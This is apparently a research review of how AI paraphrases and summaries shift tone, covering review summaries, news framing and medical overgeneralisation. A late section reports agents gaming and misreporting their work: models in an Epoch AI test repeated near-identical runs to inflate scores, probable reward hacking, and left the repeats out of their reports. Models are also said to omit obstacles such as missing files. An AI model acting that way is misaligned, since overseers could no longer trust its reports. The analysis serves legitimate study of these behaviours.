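A rewrite can score higher on valence because the model has weakened a claim or only because it has removed an insult, and an average doesn't separate the two. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) studied the removal of offensive language when nobody asks for it in *What's Taboo for You?*

The researchers started with 599 expressions, including racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms, and collected up to 45 sentences containing each one from a large corpus of web text, for a total of 23,347 sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrased each sentence three times. The prompt asked for a paraphrase without giving any guidance on style. Only 232 of the 70,041 responses were outright refusals.

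Ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics then classified a sample of sentences without knowing which were originals and which were paraphrases. The classes were 1 (formal or polite), 2 (informal), 3 (derogatory) and 4 (taboo). Two experts judged each sentence independently.

| Class of the original | Average change after paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | +0.16 |
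| Informal (2) | -0.38 |
| Derogatory (3) | -0.87 |
| Taboo (4) | -1.7 |

On average, derogatory sentences moved down almost one class, roughly from insulting to informal, and taboo sentences moved down almost two. The limits of the scale exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because a polite sentence cannot be rated below class 1 and a taboo sentence cannot be rated above class 4. Disagreement between experts would therefore make polite sentences appear to rise and taboo sentences appear to fall even if every paraphrase were faithful. Polite sentences rose only slightly, which suggests that this effect is too small to explain the fall of 1.7 for taboo sentences, although it may not be equally large at both ends.

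Ferrara and colleagues also gave the sentences to six small open models, and all six rated the derogatory and taboo ones as less offensive after paraphrasing. But the average drop for taboo sentences ranged from 0.60 to 2.33 across models, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

None of this shows that the paraphrases expressed different opinions. In one example, the writer addresses a gay man with a slur and asks whether a sexual act carries a risk of HIV. A paraphrase replaces the slur with "individual" and asks the same question. A valence scorer could easily rate the paraphrase as more positive, and in a sense it is, but the question is no more optimistic.

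In a hotel complaint, the distinction might look like this:

- **Original:** "The idiots at the front desk ignored two requests for a repair."
- **Insult removed:** "The front desk staff ignored two requests for a repair."
- **Criticism softened:** "The front desk staff were a little slow to arrange a repair."

The second version loses the guest's contempt but keeps the accusation, while the third changes the accusation as well. Removing abuse can also change the meaning. If a sentence does little except express contempt for a group, a paraphrase without the contempt loses most of what the writer meant, even if other people welcome the change.

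A paraphrase can also change an opinion without changing the tone. For example, a rewrite of a polite post opposing a new tax could weaken the opposition while staying just as polite. Digital Content Next's *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning* (2026) describes research on this by the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute. Four open models, from Meta, Google, Mistral AI and Alibaba, wrote new social media posts and improved existing ones, but did not always preserve the meaning. The researchers found that small changes can accumulate as more people use such tools, and that the instructions behind a product can influence the outcome.

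Similarly, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* found large changes in content and meaning when models revised human essays in line with human feedback. The essays and their human revisions predated the release of language models. In a randomised study of 50 people, those who wrote with a model's help produced similar changes and reported that their essays were significantly less creative. Huber and Niklaus, by contrast, concluded that the meaning of the arguments in their study stayed the same, partly from reading ten texts from each collection. They noted mostly that the models kept the structure and refined what was there. But a writer's commitment to a claim can change even if the structure doesn't, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

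### Criticism

Softening matters most in peer reviews, workplace feedback and complaints, which these experiments test only indirectly. The Amazon reviews in the Warwick study come closest, since a negative product review is a kind of complaint. Huber and Niklaus used essays that were positive on average, and Ferrara and colleagues chose sentences for their offensive vocabulary, which most peer reviews don't contain.

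The Warwick results give some reason to expect paraphrases to soften criticism. Negative texts became less negative, even when the model was asked to preserve the sentiment. For a customer whose complaint is softened, the practical effect is the same whether or not the model also weakens praise.

Valence alone is a crude measure of softened criticism. Take two sentences from an invented peer review:

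A paraphrase can make a criticism more positive by turning it into a suggestion. For example, "There is no control group, so the main claim does not follow" might become "Adding a control group would further strengthen the main claim." The paraphrase still mentions the control group, but it drops the judgment that the claim does not follow, and "further strengthen" implies that the claim already has support.

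Both sentences mention the missing control group, but the second is phrased as a courteous suggestion. Its phrase "further strengthen" implies that the claim already stands, whereas the reviewer wrote that it does not. An editor who read only the second might ask for minor changes to a paper the reviewer thought unsound.

A paraphrase can also weaken workplace feedback by leaving out a warning. A manager might write, "Your last three reports were late, and we will end the contract if this continues." A model could rewrite it as "Your last three reports were late, and we would like to see an improvement." The rewrite keeps the facts about the reports but omits the threat to end the contract, so the contractor may reasonably think that another late report would be tolerated.

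An experiment on criticism should therefore measure what readers conclude as well as the sentiment score of the text. One group could read the original reviews and another the AI rewrites, and both could say how serious the problem is, what the writer wants done and whether the paper should be accepted. Human rewrites of the same criticism would show how much of any softening is ordinary politeness. The experiment should also include favourable reviews, because blunting would make praise milder, while an upward shift would not.

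On the evidence from rewritten text so far, blunting has more support than a general upward shift:

| Rewritten text | Upward shift? | Blunting? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate tweets | Possible. The researchers reported one overall, but more extreme negative sources could explain it. | Yes. Positive and negative tweets both moved toward neutral, and scores varied less. |
| Amazon reviews | Not established | Yes, in the same study |
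| English arguments | No. Average valence fell slightly. | Consistent with it, but the sources were mostly on the positive side |
| Short German arguments | Yes, though percentages may exaggerate its size | Not established |
| Sentences with offensive language | Not tested. They became less offensive, which is a different measure. | Not tested |
| Edited posts and essays | Not tested. The finding concerns changes in meaning. | Not tested |

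## Summaries of customer reviews

Shops and travel sites now show AI summaries above their public customer reviews, so researchers can compare the two. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, examined 905 hotels on TripAdvisor and found that the AI summaries were far more positive than the guests' reviews. This is the largest upward shift yet reported for rewritten text.

### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

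The hotels were in 21 large US cities and had an average rating of 4.3 stars out of five. Quan and Shen collected the summaries in November 2025, along with 96,630 reviews, about 107 per hotel, from the previous twelve months. They scored both with VADER. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a gap of 0.23. The standard deviation of the gap was about 0.18, so if the gaps follow a bell curve, the summary outscored the reviews at roughly nine hotels in ten.

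The gap was about 0.2 for good hotels and up to 0.45 for poor ones. It peaked at ratings of about 2.5 to 3 stars and fell toward zero at five stars. Hotels with few reviews also had larger gaps. The pattern held across cities and price tiers, and when the analysis covered only the most recent six months.

Quan and Shen suggest two causes. Training for helpfulness, safety and user engagement may make a model tend to use positive wording, and the model may default to such wording when a hotel has too few reviews to provide a clear signal. Their data cannot confirm either cause because all the summaries came from one finished product.

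### What a faithful summary would score

The study compares the score of one summary with the average score of many reviews. With VADER, the two can differ a lot even if the summary is perfectly faithful.

Suppose every satisfied guest writes a five-star review scoring 0.95 and every dissatisfied guest writes a one-star review scoring -0.25. VADER's formula flattens near +1, so a score of 0.95 corresponds to word scores that sum to about 11.8, while -0.25 corresponds to a sum of -1. Suppose also that a summary is as long as the average review and has pleasant and unpleasant words in the same proportions as all the reviews together. Its word scores then sum to the average of the reviews' sums, and the formula converts that sum into a valence score.

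| Satisfied and dissatisfied guests | Average stars | Average review score | Summary score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 4.2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 5 and 5 | 3.0 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| 4 and 6 | 2.6 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 8 | 1.8 | -0.01 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.0 | -0.25 | -0.25 | 0 |

This imaginary summary includes every complaint without softening it, yet it reproduces most of the TripAdvisor result. The gap is about 0.2 for a hotel with 4.2 stars, peaks between 2.5 and 3 stars, and disappears at 5 stars. The close match is partly luck, since the two review scores are invented. If complaints scored -0.9, the peak would move to about 3.4 stars. But the general shape comes from the formula, and any hotel with mostly good reviews and a few bad ones would show a gap.

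Given this calculation, a gap of 0.23 on this measure is weak evidence that TripAdvisor's summaries are unfaithful, though the calculation doesn't prove that they are faithful. A simple check would be to draw random sentences from a hotel's reviews until they are as long as its summary, and score the result as one text. If these random extracts also averaged 0.92, the summaries themselves would account for only 0.02 of the gap.

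The larger gap at hotels with few reviews needs another explanation. The model may fall back on pleasant wording, as Quan and Shen suggest, or TripAdvisor's summaries may also draw on reviews from before the twelve-month period. A hotel with only ten recent reviews can have an unusually bad average by chance, and a summary based on several years of reviews would then look too positive by comparison.

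Human-written summaries of the same hotels would help with all of these problems, but the study has none. TripAdvisor may also have influenced the summaries' tone, since a travel site that earns money from bookings has a reason to want pleasant summaries and can ask for them in the model's instructions.

Counting opinions avoids VADER's formula. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), a program extracts the distinct positive and negative opinions from a set of reviews, and human raters read both the reviews and the extracted opinions, then check which opinions a summary mentions. If a hotel's reviews contain 20 distinct positive opinions and 10 negative ones, a summary that mentions six positive and one negative covers 30% of the praise and 10% of the criticism, so it leans positive. *Less Is More?* (2025) uses a similar test, in which judges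 choose the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions is closest to that of the reviews. Neither test would detect softened criticism, since a summary that says "a little musty" still mentions the damp. Counting distinct opinions also gives a complaint made by one guest the same weight as a complaint made by fifty.

### Single reviews and news interviews

A summary of a single review avoids the averaging problem. Alessa and colleagues, whose counts of framing changes for GPT-3.5-turbo on Amazon reviews were almost evenly balanced, also tested three small open models. Besides the 1,000 reviews of electronics, each model summarised 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. Adding up their transitions gives the share of summaries that moved to a more positive or a more negative class:

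| Model | Amazon: up | Amazon: down | Interviews: up | Interviews: down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

On the interviews, all four models shifted sentiment upward more often than downward. On the reviews, two of them clearly shifted it downward more often, and the other two shifted it in each direction about equally often. Phi-3-mini turned positive reviews neutral in 21.2% of all its Amazon summaries. Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to play down praise in product reviews.

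The difference between the two collections may come from the sources rather than the models. Suppose a model makes 20% of positive texts and 20% of negative texts neutral, and makes 5% of neutral texts positive and another 5% negative. The invented collections below differ only in how many texts of each class they contain.

| Sources (positive, neutral, negative) | Summaries moving up | Summaries moving down |
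|---|---|---|
| Reviews: 60%, 15%, 25% | 5.75% | 12.75% |
| Interviews: 15%, 35%, 50% | 11.75% | 4.75% |

The same behaviour looks pessimistic on the reviews and optimistic on the interviews. The real collections probably differ in a similar way, because most product reviews are favourable, while news interviews often concern wars, crimes and political disputes. The preprint does not give the class sizes needed to check this.

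The neutral sources allow a fairer comparison, because the upward and downward moves start from the same group. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 8.6% of all interview summaries went from neutral to negative and only 2.9% from neutral to positive. On Amazon, 2.6% went from neutral to positive and 0.5% from neutral to negative. The other three models followed the same pattern. These results count against a general upward shift, which should have made neutral interviews positive more often than negative. The neutral interviews may have started closer to the negative boundary, so that small changes in wording would push more of them over it.

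### How many of the changes are real

Some of these framing changes are probably labelling errors. The labels from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 Amazon reviews. If it made independent errors on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, it would label both correctly about 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92). Up to 15% of faithful summaries would then appear to change class, which is close to the 14.5% to 16.0% measured for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models on Amazon.

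The number of false changes is likely to be lower, because a judge that misclassifies a review will often misclassify its summary too. Some of the 8% are also reviews whose text doesn't match their star rating. Still, rates near 15% can't count as evidence of distortion until they are compared with rates for human summaries. When a peer reviewer raised this objection, Alessa and colleagues agreed that the study does not establish whether models do better or worse than people, but argued that what matters for automated systems is whether the changes are acceptable.

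In one example from the preprint, the owner of a Samsung tablet likes its price and apps, complains about storage, connections and the battery, and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and the summary of it as negative. The summary leaves out a remark that the owner still enjoys the tablet most of the time, but it mentions praise, complaints and the return. Many readers would call the summary fair, and might say that the review should not have been labeled neutral.

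The choice of reviews also limits what the Amazon figures can show. According to the reply to reviewers, the team took the 1,000 longest reviews that fitted within a length limit, although the preprint describes a random sample. The reviews averaged about 2,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than most product reviews. Long reviews are more likely to mix praise and criticism, so their class may change more easily.

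The preprint reports framing changes in 21.86% of summaries. The conference version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports 26.42%, which the university's press release gives as 26.5%. The earlier models did not get worse. The team added two newer ones with higher rates:

| Model | Amazon reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
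| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The average of these four figures and the original eight is exactly 26.42%. Labelling errors of the size estimated above would not explain rates this high, but the rates don't show whether the summaries were more positive or more negative than the reviews.

A summary's tone could also depend on where praise and complaints appear in the source. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each. On average, summaries were most similar to the opening third, for every model and both collections. A summary that gives the opening more weight will be too positive if the review starts with praise and ends with why the customer returned the product, and too negative if the complaint comes first. The average differences were small (for GPT-3.5-turbo on Amazon, a similarity of 0.848 with the opening and 0.826 with the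 middle), so this probably affects a minority of reviews.

### Readers of changed summaries

The team then tested whether changes in framing affect buying decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries would have bought the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

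Readers of the summaries were about 32 percentage points more likely to buy, or about 60% more likely in relative terms. The university and the conference paper describe this difference as a 32% increase in the likelihood of buying.

The researchers chose examples with extreme framing changes. As they told their peer reviewers, they used only neutral or negative reviews that a model had turned positive. The experiment therefore measures the effect of summaries that get the verdict badly wrong in the product's favour, not the effect of a typical summary.

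Such changes were rare in the preprint's Amazon data, occurring in 4.0% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries and 3.7% to 3.9% of the other models'. If each one raised the share of willing buyers by 32 percentage points and every other summary had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 percentage points. Summaries that turned praise neutral might offset some or all of that increase, but the experiment did not include any. The changes can still matter a great deal to an individual seller or customer.

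### Fake reviews

A summary can also become too positive because of how a site selects material for it. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, studied this on Amazon, where several programs produce each summary in sequence:

1. One program finds keywords that many reviews mention, such as "battery life".
2. Another judges whether the reviews mentioning each keyword are positive or negative about it.
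3. A small language model turns the keywords and their average sentiment into a paragraph.

Reviews that mention none of the keywords have no influence on the result. This gives an advantage to fake reviews, which sellers buy from people who often have no real opinion of the product. In reviews of products that earlier research had linked to fake-review buying, Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews were longer than authentic ones (61 words against 45), more similar to each other, and more positive even than authentic five-star reviews. When they grouped reviews by theme, 50% of the fake reviews belonged to a common theme, compared with 42% of the authentic ones.

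Suppose a product has 40 fake five-star reviews and 60 authentic reviews averaging 3.5 stars, for an overall average of 4.10. If a summary draws on 50% of the fake reviews and 42% of the authentic ones, it reflects 20 fake and about 25 authentic reviews. Their average is 4.16 stars, 0.06 higher than the average of all the reviews.

The effect on Amazon's real summaries was similarly small. Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,921 products in September 2025 and used RateBud, a commercial site that grades review credibility, to identify those with suspicious reviews. GPT-4.1 estimated the star rating that each summary paragraph would suggest to a reader. Among products from outside sellers, the paragraphs for suspicious products suggested ratings about 0.1 stars higher than those for other products with similar ratings in the same search results. With a second scorer, the difference was about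 0.15 stars.

Nobody knows which reviews are fake, and the suspicious products might differ from others in other ways. Zhai and Ching therefore also compared products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, with those of outside sellers. The products Amazon sold had less positive summaries for their ratings, but only below about $100. Sellers usually refund the purchase price to people who write fake reviews, so faking reviews of expensive goods costs more. The price pattern makes fake reviews a more convincing explanation than a general difference between Amazon and other sellers.

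The sales data are consistent with this. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by around 20% relative to other products.

This can happen without preference training. Even if the language model reported the keywords and their sentiment faithfully, the summary would still be too positive because fake reviews had too much influence on both. Authentic praise might have a similar advantage if satisfied customers tend to repeat the same few points while each unhappy customer has a different problem. Zhai and Ching did not test that possibility.

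Their results do not suggest that Amazon's summaries are too positive overall. In their regressions, the typical paragraph seems to imply a rating below the product's actual average, by about a quarter of a star with one scorer and more than 0.8 stars with the other. The scorers disagree too much for either figure to be reliable. Still, the summaries scored above the reviews on TripAdvisor but below the star ratings on Amazon, so whether summaries are more or less positive on average may depend on the measure as well as the site.

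### Balanced and positive-only summaries

Some sites deliberately show only the good points from reviews. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, lists the electronics retailer Newegg and the car dealer CarMax as examples, and Amazon and Apple's App Store as sites with balanced summaries.

Their field experiment gives some idea of what a business gains from this choice. For nine months from November 2024, a large car-selling site in Asia randomly assigned 152,634 users to see no review summary or one of six kinds. Balanced summaries listed strengths and weaknesses, while positive-only ones listed only strengths. Each type was attributed to AI, to a human editor or to nobody. The researchers recorded how often users who viewed a car requested a dealer appointment and how often they bought the car.

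| Summary | Label | Appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.49% | 0.09% |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 0.10% |
| Balanced | Human editor | 2.41% | 0.14% |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 0.05% |
| Positive only | None | 2.70% | 0.12% |
| Positive only | Human editor | 2.70% | 0.16% |
| Positive only | AI | 2.47% | 0.12% |

Among summaries with an AI label, the balanced version led to more appointments than the positive-only version but fewer than half as many purchases (38 against 87). Choi and colleagues think readers trust an AI summary to reflect many reviews, so they find the strengths worth investigating but the weaknesses harder to accept when paying about $62,000 for a car. Without a label, the positive-only version led to more appointments, but the difference in purchases was not statistically significant.

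The purchase counts are small, and cars are an unusual product. Even so, a site that labels its summaries as AI-generated could have a strong commercial reason to leave out a product's weaknesses, and it can do so with a single instruction to the model.

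## Summaries of news, company reports, research and the model's own work

A hotel review is mostly opinion, so changing its valence usually changes its content. News articles, company reports and research papers mostly state facts, and a summary can make those facts look better or worse without changing the emotional wording. Researchers who study these texts often measure something other than valence, so their results can't simply be combined with the results for reviews.

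### Framing in news

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured how often news summaries are "framed", meaning that they steer the reader toward one interpretation of events, for instance through evaluative words, blame or selective emphasis. This differs from a framing change, in which a summary changes class.

In one of their examples, a human summary reports a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products that contain animals. That wording makes little sense, since all meat products contain animals. The model's summary also frames the story as a scandal and is more negative than the human one.

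Framing can make a story more positive or more negative. For example, a summary could turn a plain sentence about a cut in interest rates into one about welcome relief for homeowners or one about growing fears for the economy. Both would count as framed, so summaries with a high framing rate could be more positive than their sources overall, more negative or neither.

The benchmark contains 15,499 summaries from 27 systems, ranging from small older models such as BART to GPT-4, Claude and Llama. The sources are BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence human summary. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in framing analysis also labelled 320 of the model-written summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the expert and the three models was 0.616 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected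 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The experts confirmed 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, but they also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had called "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each summary as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed one, instead of 1 or 0. If the jury labels a share q of a model's summaries as framed, the calibrated rate is

rate = 0.163 + 0.615q

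The calibration would give a rate of 16.3% even to a model that never framed anything. It also shrinks differences, turning jury rates of 30% and 60% into 35% and 53%. It assumes that the jury makes errors equally often on every system's summaries. The experts checked only summaries by models, so that assumption is untested for the human summaries used as the baseline.

On this measure, people framed 31% of health and science summaries and about 53% of politics summaries. Many of the larger models exceeded these human rates, and nearly all of them did on politics. The smaller models often fell below them, partly because their summaries were too poorly written to convey a clear interpretation.

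Model size does not explain the pattern, because the larger versions within a family of models framed slightly less. Training on examples may matter more. Models fine-tuned on XSum's human summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than versions without that training, so some of the excess in large chatbots may arise because they were not trained to write plain BBC-style sentences. The chatbots have also had preference training, which BART has not, but they differ from BART in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether preference training is a cause.

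The class changes that Alessa and colleagues counted in broadcast interviews are better evidence of the direction of change in news, but they were mixed.

### Amplified tone in company reports

A summary could also exaggerate the tone of its source, the opposite of blunting it. The slope of the line used earlier would then be above 1, so a source at +0.4 might become +0.5 and one at -0.4 might become -0.5. This could plausibly happen with company reports. A report on a bad year may surround the losses with cheerful generalities, and a summary that drops the generalities will be more negative. A report on a good year may contain pages of standard risk warnings, and a summary without them will be more positive.

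Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, reported that GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries of annual reports and earnings calls amplified the tone of the originals. They withdrew the paper in October 2025, after a co-author could not reproduce key results using the method it described. The withdrawal notice doesn't identify which results failed, so the claim of amplification should not count as evidence. The claim is easy to cite by mistake because it still appears in the online abstract. The failed replication also doesn't show that summaries of company reports blunt the tone.

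A new test would need some care with measurement. A common score for financial texts is

tone = (P - N) / (P + N)

where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative words from a list made for finance. A report with 60 positive and 40 negative words scores +0.2. If a summary kept 20 of those words at random, its score would still average +0.2, but about a fifth of such summaries would score below 0 or above +0.4. Short texts therefore have more scattered scores than long ones even when the summariser has no bias. A wider spread of scores in the summaries is weak evidence of amplification, and a slope above 1 is better evidence.

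Another approach is to measure the conclusion a reader draws. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model that reads either a company disclosure or a compressed summary of one. From that text alone, the model estimates the probability that the company's shares will return less than -5%, between -5% and +5%, or more than +5% over the next quarter.

Estimates of this kind can distinguish three patterns. Blunting would make the estimates less extreme after both weak and strong quarters, and amplification would make them more extreme. An upward shift would make a rise seem more likely in both cases. But the "investor" is a language model, and people may respond differently to the same summary.

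### Research findings that become too broad

Suppose a trial reports that patients who took a drug for 12 weeks slept 20 minutes longer than patients on a placebo. A summary might read, "Patients who take the drug sleep longer." The summary covers all patients and any length of treatment, and it leaves out how small the difference was. This overclaiming is a kind of optimism about the finding, but a valence score would probably miss it because neither sentence contains an emotional word.

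Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, collecting 4,900 summaries. They classed a text as generalised if its results included at least one of these:

- a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied
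- a recommendation to do something

The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 abstracts from medical journals. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
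| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most of the changes broadened the conclusions. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three. The paper describes Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions, but that figure is an odds ratio. Based on the table, the summaries were about four and a half times as likely to contain them.

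Asking for accuracy made every model tested that way, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more likely to produce generalised summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. Another possible explanation is that the request led models to write fuller summaries. A single broad claim is enough to class a summary as generalised, so fuller summaries would have given the models more chances to make one.

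The problem is largely confined to the medical abstracts, at least in the older models. The newer models summarised only medical abstracts. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, which left little room for an increase. With the simple request, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries contained one, as did 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 86 of Claude 2's and 83 of Llama 2's.

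Each full article also had a human-written summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for other experts. These summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the human ones. If 30% of the human summaries had contained such a conclusion (an invented figure), 68% of the models' summaries would have. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers might have done worse than the experts, but the human summaries still provide a control that the TripAdvisor study lacked.

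It is less certain how much the broader wording misleads readers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified each claim, and a change from "was associated" to "is associated" may matter little to a reader. In a draft of the paper, the number of summaries that changed from past to present tense equals the total number of overgeneralised summaries for all four older models and every prompt. Either tense changes account for much of the effect, or the table contains a row copied by mistake.

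A summary can broaden a claim without making it more positive. One abstract reported that disinformation had harmed participants' beliefs about climate change, and ChatGPT-4's summary extended the finding to people in general. Another reported that coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 turned this into a general statement about coffee.

Other summaries are more favourable than their sources as well as broader. Researchers found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that age group. The study counts all these cases together, so it is evidence that summaries tend to overclaim, but it can't show that they favour good news.

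### Spin in the source

Some overclaiming in summaries is already in the source paper. Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a result look better than the data justify. For example, a trial's main outcome may show no benefit, while the abstract highlights an improvement in one small group of patients. A model that summarises this abstract faithfully will repeat the spin.

Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their standard, so a summary that repeated its spin would count as accurate. To test whether models repeat spin, researchers would need to compare summaries with the trial's results, or write two abstracts for the same trial, one with spin and one without, and see whether the summaries differ. Repeated spin also differs from changes of tone in paraphrase, because a model has to depart from its source to correct it.

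### Why summaries might overclaim

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may contribute. Raters may score a confident, widely applicable answer above a careful one, and they cite earlier findings that RLHF led models to express unwarranted confidence. A model trained on such ratings could learn to drop qualifications even if the raters didn't prefer cheerful wording.

They did not compare any model before and after preference training. As indirect support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a "Research Preview", overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. But a preview may have had as much preference training as a finished product. The Claude models are also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because Anthropic trains them on preferences too, yet their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

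The results for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also give some reason to doubt that preference training causes generalised summaries. The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word, than at 0.7. If preference training had made broad claims the most probable wording, they should have remained common at temperature 0. Only 400 of the summaries used that setting, so the result doesn't refute the explanation.

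The tendency might come from the base model instead. Scientists often generalise beyond their evidence, and a model trained to predict scientific writing would learn to do the same. Generalisations already appeared in 88% of the general science abstracts, so a model could have many examples of this wording to learn from.

### Models' reports on their own work

When a model works as an agent, it often finishes with a report on what it did. This report is also a summary, but its source is a record of actions and results that the reader may never see.

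*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better method for training language models. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's did not improve performance.

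Both models' reports gave a better impression of the results than a full account of the runs would have. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck. If a method's true gain is zero and its measured gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. A reader who knew about the other nine runs would discount that result, but Sol's report did not mention the repeats, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures.

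The reports also described the new methods in detail, even though the methods did little, and the reports barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye concede that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The reports were misleading mostly because of what they left out. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, and it did not mention that method either.

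These omissions involve more than pleasant phrasing. In their working records, both models recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think the repeats were probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. They leave open how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

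Inflated reports of an agent's own work may therefore have a different cause from changes of tone in paraphrases. A model that paraphrases a guest's complaint has no result of its own to inflate, but an agent may have been trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded success. If the grader sometimes relied on the agent's report, a false claim of success could also have earned the reward. That could happen without any human preference for positive wording, though Epoch AI's test did not examine the models' training.

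Agents can also leave out whatever stopped them from finishing a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention such obstacles, for example a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. If a manager asks for total sales across four regions and one region's file is missing, a report that totals the other three without mentioning the gap may be entirely neutral in tone and still make the work look complete.

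OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. So in many of the cases, the models could report the obstacle but did not by default.

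## Do raters and reward models favour positive wording?

If preference training makes rewrites more positive, raters or the reward models trained on their judgements probably favour positive wording. Several studies have found signs of such a preference in ordinary chatbot answers. Most of those answers have no source text, so a warm tone in them is not an error, though it would be in a paraphrase of a complaint.

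### Tone in preference data

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, tried to explain why chatbots in simulated group chats sounded more cheerful than people. They used VADER to score the sentiment of answers in two preference datasets: PRISM, where people rated the answers from 0 to 100, and UltraFeedback, where AI rated them from 0 to 10. They counted an answer as preferred if its rating was above the midpoint and as rejected if it was below. Preferred answers were more positive on average than rejected ones in both datasets, and the gap was larger in PRISM.

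The paper plots the averages but does not state the size of either gap. Its significance level, p < 0.001, doesn't show that the gaps are large, because UltraFeedback alone supplied more than 500,000 answers, enough to make even a trivial gap statistically significant.

The comparison also pools answers to different prompts. Suppose half of the answers are recipes and half are advice about debt, and that within each topic the preferred and rejected answers are equally positive:

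| Topic | Average valence | Answers rated above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | +0.8 | 80% |
| Debt | +0.1 | 50% |

In that case, most of the preferred answers are recipes. Preferred answers average 0.53 and rejected ones 0.30, even though no rater favoured the more positive answer to any prompt. A reward model could not learn a preference for positive wording from these data, because it is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

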